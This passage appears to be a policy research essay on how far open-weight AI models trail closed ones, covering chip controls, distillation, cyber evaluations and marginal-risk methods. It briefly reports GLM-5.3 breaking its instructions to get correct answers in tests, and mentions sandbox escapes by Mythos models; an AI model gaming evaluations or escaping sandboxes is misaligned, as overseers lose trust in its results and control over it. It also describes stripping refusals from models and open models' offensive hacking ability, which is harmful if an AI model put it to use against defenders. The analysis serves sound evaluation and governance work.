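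The controls have also had a large gap. They covered the sale of American chips but not their use over the internet, so Chinese companies rented chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a license to supply American chips to a data center outside the United States if the center gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

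Moonshot would expect the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power, according to the same Reuters sources. A longer interval lengthens the lead even if each new model is no further behind on the day it appears. Suppose Moonshot were the only open developer and each release matched the closed models of four months earlier. With releases every six months, an open version of a new closed capability would arrive four to ten months later, or seven on average. With releases every twelve months, the average wait would be ten months.

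Other developers would fill part of the interval. Z.AI has partly opened its own data center, which uses Chinese chips. In November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to Z.AI, performs as well as models three or four times that size. Both developments support a criticism mentioned in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, that chip controls mainly help China's own chip industry grow. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also describes Chinese companies responding to higher costs with models that need less computing power. Anthropic answers that finding better methods takes a lot of computing power, because researchers have to run many experiments. It argues that these innovations have not so far made up for the shortage of chips.

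American policy has also changed direction more than once. Commey notes that in January 2026 the government relaxed its rules on sending H200-class chips to China, replacing a presumption that it would refuse a license with case-by-case review. Ten months later it tightened the rules on foreign data centers. Companies deciding how long to hold back a model can't count on all of a lead that depends on licenses, because a later decision might shorten it.

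### How restraint itself moves the lead

Holding back a release leaves a company's private lead intact and may slow followers by denying them outputs to learn from. Followers rush to learn from new models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The American security agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By contrast, as of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were closed to the general public.

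Withholding Mythos did not prevent GLM-5.3 from arriving about four months later with strong hacking skills. While preparing GLM-5.3, Z.AI's researchers tried to learn from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled their results, so they switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. When one company holds back a model, followers therefore lose only the difference between that model and the next best one they can learn from. They would lose more under an agreement covering every closed developer near the frontier.

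Hiding only a model's answers about hacking or biology would probably not prevent others from using distillation to copy its dangerous skills. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire such skills even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

How much of the lead development restraint uses up depends on whether followers slow down too. Let p be the length of a pause in months, and s the fraction by which they slow down during it. Then

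new lead = L − p × (1 − s)

A six-week pause, like the one Anthropic has imposed on pretraining, cuts a four-month lead to about two and a half months if research stops completely and followers continue at the same pace. If followers slow by half, the lead falls to about three and a quarter months. If they stop too, it stays at four months.

The value of s depends on how much followers rely on distillation, which is unsettled. A follower that can only copy would keep improving until it had learned what it could from the last public model, and would then have to wait. A follower with its own experts, chips and reinforcement learning would hardly slow down. A leader that restrains development therefore loses the least ground to followers that can only copy, and they would also struggle to overtake it if it paused for too long.

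The case for lengthening the lead is strongest when closed developers intend to use the extra time. If controls on chips and distillation raised the lead from four months to six, closed developers could stop work for six weeks and still be four and a half months ahead. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) argues for the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and for sanctions on Chinese laboratories, on the grounds that they would give American companies more time to make their models safe.

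The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September would require a much longer lead. To slow down by a full year and still be four months ahead, closed developers would need a lead of 16 months. That is within the range Anthropic thinks possible, but its scenario describes 2028, which is too late for a pause in 2027.

A longer lead also does not make any company wait. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race with China would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures, so a longer lead should reduce that pressure. But Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They would still be racing one another even if China were two years behind, and only an agreement or a law would change that.

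### Bringing open developers in

An agreement can also gain time by admitting the developers that would otherwise end it, because the first outsider to publish a comparable model sets its limit. Suppose two Chinese developers would publish such a model after four and five months, and an American one after seven. If only the American developer joins, the limit stays at four months. If only the faster Chinese developer joins, it rises to five, and if both Chinese developers join, it rises to seven.

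In December 2026 the best open models are Chinese, so an agreement limited to American publishers would not lengthen the lead, though it could prevent them from shortening it later. The US government is trying to strengthen these publishers, and Commey notes that its AI plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. If American companies came to publish the best open models, chip controls on China would no longer determine how long the lead was.

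American law could apply to these companies, but lawmakers often leave open models out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a 2026 House bill, would require large developers to be able to shut a model down or cut off customers. Mowshowitz finds that the bill in effect exempts open models, which cannot have such a switch.

An open developer could join the agreement and still publish its weights. It could offer a new model through its own servers, with filters and monitoring, and publish the weights two months later. If every leading open developer did this, the lead over downloadable models would grow by two months without slowing anyone's training. The developer would risk losing users to a rival that published at once, so a promise to wait would be easier to keep if its rivals made it too.

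There are few signs that China will limit weight releases. According to Commey, the government promotes the spread of Chinese AI abroad, and R1 and Kimi K3 are products of that policy. In May 2026 Anthropic thought Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models to themselves, which would lengthen the lead without any agreement. But Moonshot and Z.AI have since published the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

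Talks between the two governments have so far produced little that would bind a publisher. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

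Attempts to lengthen the lead could make cooperation harder. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that, after the American security agencies published their advisory, China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Anthropic expects the opposite effect because it thinks China will be most willing to engage on safety when the United States is far ahead. Neither prediction has been tested much.

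Amodei thinks cooperation is most likely on preventing AI-made biological weapons, which would threaten China as much as anyone. The United States and China could agree to withhold the weights of models that fail a test for this one danger. Chinese developers would give up much less than under a general pause, and the delay would cover a danger that Amodei expects will take years to build defenses against.

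## How long the lead is and whether it is shrinking

Raschka's three months on general tests and Barry's six to seven months in hacking are two of several measurements of the lead. Measurements from 2026 range from two to eight months, because open models copy some skills faster than others and researchers count the months in different ways. On general tests the lead has gone up and down since 2024 without clearly shrinking, but in hacking it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026.

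### General ability

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it compared the best open and closed scores since January 2023. On average, open models reached a given score 3.5 months after closed ones (90 percent confidence interval, 1.1 to 5.3 months). The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

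In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the gap again, with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months. This is a month longer than the first study's estimate, but it doesn't show that the lead had grown, because four months is well inside the first study's interval and the two averages cover different things. The first study averaged over levels of ability across almost three years, and the second over days in a period of about five months.

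Both studies also use a lenient standard for catching up. To allow for noise in the 2026 scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamplings of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap would be six months.

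The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found gaps longer than four months. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released on 16 June, similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Raschka uses a third index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open release, Raschka counts the days from when a public closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. By this count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

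### How the lag grows between releases

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December. The closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1, was by then 93 days old, so the lag had grown from 64 days to 93. The lag grows by one day every day and drops only when a better open model comes out. If none does before 1 February 2027, the lag will reach 153 days on that date.

The lag at release applies only to the highest level that the new open model reaches. Claude Fable 5, an earlier and weaker model, came out around 9 June. Unless another open model matched it sooner, it had no open equivalent until Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived 148 days later. In that case, the same release ended both a 148-day lead and a 64-day lead. The lag at release is therefore close to the shortest lead a closed developer can expect, and a model that comes out soon after an open release will usually keep its lead for longer.

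This matters for an agreement with a fixed delay. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5.1 by 60 days, the model would have come out four days before the open equivalent. A 90-day delay would have outlasted the lead by 26 days, although it would have fit within the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December.

The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December, and 177 days behind on 3 December. If only American companies published weights, closed developers' lead would be nearly twice as long as it is now.

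Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This average gap between countries overstates the lead that closed developers had over open ones, because in some of those years Meta, an American company, published some of the best open models.

All these figures also apply only if the user has enough hardware to run the models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject.

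### Hacking

In its July 2026 study, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used short tasks that each test a narrow skill, and long simulated attacks in which a model must plan and carry out many steps on its own.

The narrow tasks include finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. Of these, 18 are for technical people with little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that were four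 months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the main simulated attack, called "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines in four sections and must complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new.

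Together, these results give a lag of four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has only a few of them and cannot tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark favors a more general explanation, that open models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalize less well than closed ones (Clark, 2026). If so, the longer lag is the better guide to real attacks, which rarely consist of one isolated task. The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one, since nobody is defending it and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

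Safeguards and cost barely hindered the open models. V4-Pro rarely refused, and mainly on tasks that involved taking programs apart. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro 28 cents, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The institute made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

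Kimi K3 came out a few weeks after those tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten. Four public closed models had already done so, the best of them in seven runs out of ten.

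In October 2026, Barry estimated the lead at six to seven months, using a hacking-specific version of Epoch AI's index. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the best open model on that version.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the lag is counted. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 from January until June, when a new one scores 110, and an open model reaches 100 in July. Raschka counts from when a closed model first reached 100, which gives a lag of six months. Epoch AI's rule of May 2026 counts from the last date on which the best closed model was no better than the open one, which gives a lag of one month. Raschka's rule suits a lead-only agreement better, because the lead starts when a closed model first reaches a level.

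The two rules, together with the allowance for noise, can produce very different lags for the same model. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out. On Epoch AI's index it was not behind, because its score was not significantly lower than the best closed model's.

The choice of skill affects the measured lead as much as the rule does. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in general, but it was only five months behind on the British institute's narrow hacking tasks. CAISI itself found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general but only about four months behind in hacking, where it was similar to Opus 4.6. In the autumn figures, by contrast, the lag in hacking is about twice the general lag, so hacking is not always the skill that open models are slowest to copy. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind in September on a test of reasoning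 about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on well-known tests. Epoch AI writes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. The results for GLM-5.2 fit this. Its developer, Z.AI, placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. When CAISI ran a well-known public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent, six points below GPT-5.5. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, it scored 42 percent, 36 points below GPT-5.5.

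Tuning may not explain all of that difference. A test can show only a small gap when most models score near the top. On one set of school competition problems, GLM-5.2 even scored higher than Claude Mythos Preview, 97.8 percent to 95.0. Hard, unpublished tests are a better guide for an agreement about dangerous skills, and they usually show larger gaps.

Finally, researchers mostly measure public closed models, but a company's best model may be private. Epoch AI gives this as another reason its estimate may be too low, since it can score only models with enough public test results.

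### Is the lead shrinking?

The table lists the main measurements in the order in which they appeared.

| Published | Source | Open models | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | The best since 2023 | General | 3.5 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The best from January to May | General | 4 months on average |
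| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

Comparing these sources does not give a sound trend, because they use different tests and rules. A trend needs the same method applied at several dates. Between the first and last rows for general ability, the lead appears unchanged over a year, but measured from CAISI's eight months in May, it appears to fall by more than half.

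Raschka gives figures for how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in general ability. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November. The lag has fallen since early 2025, but only to roughly its level in the summer of 2024. A line through the last three points would reach zero within a couple of years, while a line that also included Llama would be much flatter. Four releases are too few to tell which trend is right.

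Some graphs show the lag falling much more sharply. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, responds to a graph from Twitter, based on an Artificial Analysis index, in which the lag almost vanishes in the latest months. The post's author redrew the graph with Epoch AI's index and got a noticeably different result. The author suspects that the original graph did not account for the ceiling on test scores.

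Such a ceiling can make a gap look smaller than it is. A model that solves 95 percent of tasks fails half as often as one that solves 90 percent, but their average scores differ by only five points. As tests become easy for every leading model, the differences in their average scores shrink even if the stronger models keep pulling ahead. Epoch AI avoids much of this problem by estimating each test's difficulty along with each model's ability. A forecast that the lead will soon be gone should therefore not rest on plain averages.

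The evidence that the lead is shrinking is stronger for hacking. AISI measured a lead of six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in 2026, using 70 tasks chosen to allow the comparison. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. Barry's October estimate of six to seven months could mean that the jumps widened the gap again, or it could only reflect the use of a different index.

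### What a month of lead is worth

A lead measured in months shows how long closed developers have before open-weight models catch up, but not how much better their models are. If AI improves quickly, even a short lead can mean a large difference in ability.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures ability by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are largely about software. Its earlier estimate was about seven months. If L is the lead and T is the doubling time, a closed model can handle tasks that are longer than the open model's by a factor of

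2^(L/T)

If closed models lead by four months and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, closed models can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as open-weight models can. At the earlier pace of doubling, the same advantage would have required a lead of nearly eight months. METR's best public results in November were on tasks of up to 27 hours, so a model four months behind on the same trend would manage tasks of up to about 12.5 hours.

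| Lead | Factor if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 93 days | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 to 7 months | 3.2 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 2.2 |

The lead in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability grows. The British institute's figure of six to ten months in 2025 would be a factor of 1.8 to 2.7 at the old pace, and its figure of four to seven months in 2026 would be a factor of 2.2 to 3.8 at the new one. This assumes that hacking improves at the same rate as performance on METR's tasks and that the old pace still held in 2025, which it may not have. METR put the task length at about an hour in March 2025, and reaching 27 hours by November 2026 takes almost five doublings, or roughly one every four months. At that rate, six to ten months would be a factor of 2.8 to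 5.7, and the difference in ability would have shrunk along with the lead.

In October 2025 the best closed model was an average of seven points ahead of the best open one on Epoch AI's index of model ability, about the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the first five months of 2026 it was eight points ahead, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The confidence intervals overlap (0 to 14 and 7 to 11), so these figures give no reason to think the lead grew or shrank.

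### When an open model caught up with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. The time it took an open model to do the same is the clearest available measure of closed models' lead in a dangerous capability.

A public test called ExploitBench comes closest to measuring this skill. It contains 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the code and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 stages it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

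| Model | Available from | ExploitBench score from CAISI | ExploitBench score from Z.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026, to selected users | 57.2 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 16 June 2026 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 16 July 2026, weights later that month | 32, tested with AISI | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 25 August 2026 | Not given | 54.4 |

In June and July, open models were far behind the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could not use any of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so with 20 of them on average.

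GLM-5.3 nearly closed that distance. Z.AI's own page for the model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports a score of 54.4. The page's scores for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are two to three points higher than CAISI's. If its score for GLM-5.3 is too high by the same amount, CAISI would have put the model at about 52, some five points below Mythos Preview. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says every gain came from further training, during which hacking skill grew faster than the company expected. Its exploit score more than doubled in ten weeks without a new base model, so the lead could be shorter than the time needed to train one.

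Outside testers broadly agree that GLM-5.3 is strong, but not on whether it equals Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, wrote on 29 September that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", and named GLM-5.3. Anthropic had predicted this. They also report that CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, which compares it only with other open models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model carried out multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, it broke its instructions to get the right answers. Such cheating can inflate a score, although Z.AI says it blocked most of the internet and removed records that could have given answers away.

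Barry's estimate of six to seven months raises more doubt. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives late January to late February, before Mythos Preview was announced, which would mean GLM-5.3 had matched Opus 4.6 and its contemporaries but not yet Mythos Preview. Counting back from the estimate's publication in October gives mid-March to mid-April, which just reaches the announcement.

On balance, 25 August 2026 is the best date for the catch-up, as long as one accepts a near match in building attacks. It is the day on which Z.AI published the weights, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a technical note on the release. The length of the lead depends on the starting point:

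- Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, six months before the weights came out.
- It announced the model and gave it to selected defenders in April, four to five months before.
- It released Fable 5 to the public around 9 June, 77 days before. On Z.AI's page Fable 5 scores 78.0 on ExploitBench, well above Mythos Preview.

The value of withholding Mythos Preview starts in April, when Anthropic might otherwise have released it. Fable 5 ended much of that restraint about two months later, when it gave the public guarded access to a model at least as good at building attacks. The delay was about two months and the lead four to five, so the delay set the limit in the formula. Anthropic left more than half of the lead unused, at least for keeping the capability from the public.

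Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for up to two weeks because of the model's hacking skill, and first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released the weights three days before its deadline, so the delay added only 11 days to the lead.

Even Z.AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, expected the catch-up to take longer. When the company launched GLM-5.2 in June, he predicted "Mythos-class" models within six to nine months, according to LatestLY's *Beijing-Based Z.ai Launches GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model*. GLM-5.3 arrived about two months later. Closed companies know less about their competitors' plans than the competitors themselves do, so they can hardly count on predicting the end of a lead to within a few months.

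Closed models had also improved by then. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, slightly above Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). But on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that require a working attack, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, while Fable 5 solved 247 and Sol solved 293. noze points out that Z.AI adjusted those hours for the speed at which each model produces text, so they are not actual elapsed time. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it says is even better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

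## How much extra risk lies between the best open and the best closed model

The months before GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview were worth protecting only if releasing Mythos Preview publicly in that period would have caused extra harm. The running example sets this monthly harm, m, at 1 unit, but nobody has measured it. The closest method comes from research on the opposite question of how much harm an open release adds.

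### Six steps for judging an open release

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, argued that the critical question about open models was their marginal risk, compared with closed models or with older technology. A few months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into a procedure, which they adapted from the way security specialists analyze threats. It has six steps:

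1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist already, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond what those defenses can handle.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defenses, perhaps with the help of open models.
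6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

For example, an open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. This does not show any marginal risk if the same information is on the internet, or if finding it was never the hard part of an attack.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two threats. They found that open image models had clearly added harm by letting people make sexual images of specific individuals without their consent, often on an ordinary laptop. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software. They knew of no successful attack of this kind with an open model, and defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But that judgment, from March 2024, assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between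 attack and defense.

The same steps work for a closed release if the baseline changes. Step 2 now covers what people can already do with the best open model, and step 4 covers what the closed model adds with its safeguards switched off. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for comparisons with closed models and warned against assuming that closed releases are safe, because their safeguards can fail too.

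### Precautions that depend on the distance from the frontier

The risk framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 bases its safeguards for open developers on how their model compares with the best closed models. If the model exceeds them, the framework calls for the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring after release. If the model is level with them, it calls for standardized tests and shared safety guidance. Simplified tests and self-governance are enough for a model well below them.

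Developers following the framework have to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by retraining it, rather than how it behaves when released. Most users could not do this retraining themselves, but one professional team can strip out the safeguards and post the result for everyone else.

Under a rule like this, each time a closed company releases a stronger model, an open model of fixed ability falls further behind the frontier and needs fewer precautions. If withheld models count as part of the frontier, an open developer could take light precautions with a model stronger than anything the public has. If only public models count, a closed developer that holds back a release keeps the precautions expected of the next open model higher than they would otherwise be. This would be a benefit of restraint that the formula leaves out, but only where open developers follow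 the rule.

### When each side cites the other

OpenAI had to make this kind of comparison in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss, its first large open-weight language model in years. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. It first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

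The biology version did well on written questions. Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead of o3, OpenAI's closed model, on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the final version of gpt-oss, shows o3 ahead, by 1.2 points according to Zhang. All the models beat 63 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80 percent that the experts' most common answers would have earned. Every model scored below the median expert's 42 percent on finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures.

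OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models, at first mainly DeepSeek's R1. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, found the retrained gpt-oss about three to five points better than R1 with a browser. Before OpenAI had finished, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI tested both and found them competitive with gpt-oss, so it concluded that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, though the same model would have looked like more of an advance a few weeks earlier.

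Any developer, open or closed, can argue that its model adds little risk beyond that of existing models, including its rivals' latest open and closed releases. Total risk can build up through many such small additions, so Wallace and colleagues recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

A closed developer, however, has a stronger case for justifying a release by citing an equally capable open model than an open developer has for citing a closed one. In the running example, the closed model allows 1 unit of harm a month despite its safeguards, and the open one allows 5. If the closed model comes out first, the open release adds 4 units a month. If the open model comes out first, the closed release adds almost nothing, because anyone able to trick the closed model could use the open one instead.

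For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that answered harmful questions, as an upper limit on what attackers might extract from the public version. If the public version's safeguards worked, attackers could extract less than that, so the comparison understates the risk gpt-oss added. The comparison with other open models is fairer, but it probably overstates the added risk, because OpenAI did not retrain those models for harm and so underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

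A group of closed developers could avoid some of the circularity by fixing the baseline on an agreed date. Suppose they make six releases in a year, each adding 0.3 units of monthly harm to what was available just before. Each release looks small against a moving baseline, but together they add 1.8 units to a baseline fixed in January. The moving baseline is still the right one for deciding whether to hold back a particular model, because withholding it cannot undo what others have already released. The fixed baseline shows how much harm the whole industry's releases add together. Zhang warns that shared baselines are often hard to establish, so companies would do better to agree on one before they have a model to defend.

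### Harm that depends on a threshold

So far m has stood for a steady flow of harm. Some misuse, such as writing more convincing scam messages, grows gradually with a model's ability. Other misuse depends on a threshold. A person who can't complete an attack gains little from a model that fails at the same step, but a great deal from one that can complete the attack.

For harm of this kind, the gap matters only when the threshold lies between the two models, so that the closed model can finish the attack and the open model can't. That is when m is highest. If neither model can finish the attack, releasing the closed one adds no risk. Once the open model can too, m drops close to zero, even if the closed model is still much better at everything else.

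This drop is permanent because nobody can recall published weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 but could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

When risk jumps at certain thresholds, a rule that delays every model is wasteful. Suppose closed developers lead by four months all year and hold back every release for that long. The public loses 0.5 units of benefits a month, or 6 over the year. If only one release crosses a dangerous threshold, the rule prevents 4 units of harm, for a net loss of 2. Delaying only that release would prevent the same 4 units of harm while losing 2 units of benefits, for a net gain of 2.

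Companies can be this selective only if they can tell which model crosses the threshold. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected clear answers to become harder to get. If tests can't distinguish the dangerous model from the others, companies have to choose between delaying too many models and failing to delay the dangerous one.

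#### Which thresholds open models have reached

By the end of August 2026, open models had reached some of the thresholds that made Mythos Preview alarming in April. The table compares their results with the first or best results from closed models.

| Threshold | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Mythos Preview, April 2026, 3 runs in 10 | Kimi K3, July 2026, 1 run in 10 |
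| Turn known flaws in Chrome into full control of the program | 20 of 41 flaws, the average for the best models in July 2026 | Kimi K3, none of 41; GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's overall score in August |
| Finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that includes industrial equipment | A later version of Mythos Preview, 3 runs in 10 | No published result from AISI |
| Outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting | Reached by 2025 | No equivalent government test |

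The closed results for the two simulated attacks come from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and its later tests. An open model succeeded at the first attack less than four months after a closed model first did. AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's single success that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

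Kimi K3 succeeded in one run out of ten, compared with seven out of ten for the best public closed model. If each run has an independent 10 percent chance, an attacker needs 12 runs with Kimi K3 to reach a 70 percent chance of at least one success. This number is rough because each rate comes from only ten runs. The extra runs cost only money in a private copy of the target, but on a live network each failure might set off an alarm. Wallace and colleagues made the same distinction when they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at professional hacking challenges to solve 75 percent of them. Retrying that often might suit someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden.

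The threshold also depends on the attacker. In June 2026, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that open models could not yet run a whole campaign for criminals, but were already useful to experts hunting for bugs. Lawfare, which ran the same article, interpreted a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments could no longer keep offensive AI in friendly hands. Open models may therefore have crossed the threshold for skilled attackers months before Kimi K3 finished the network attack.

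#### Biology

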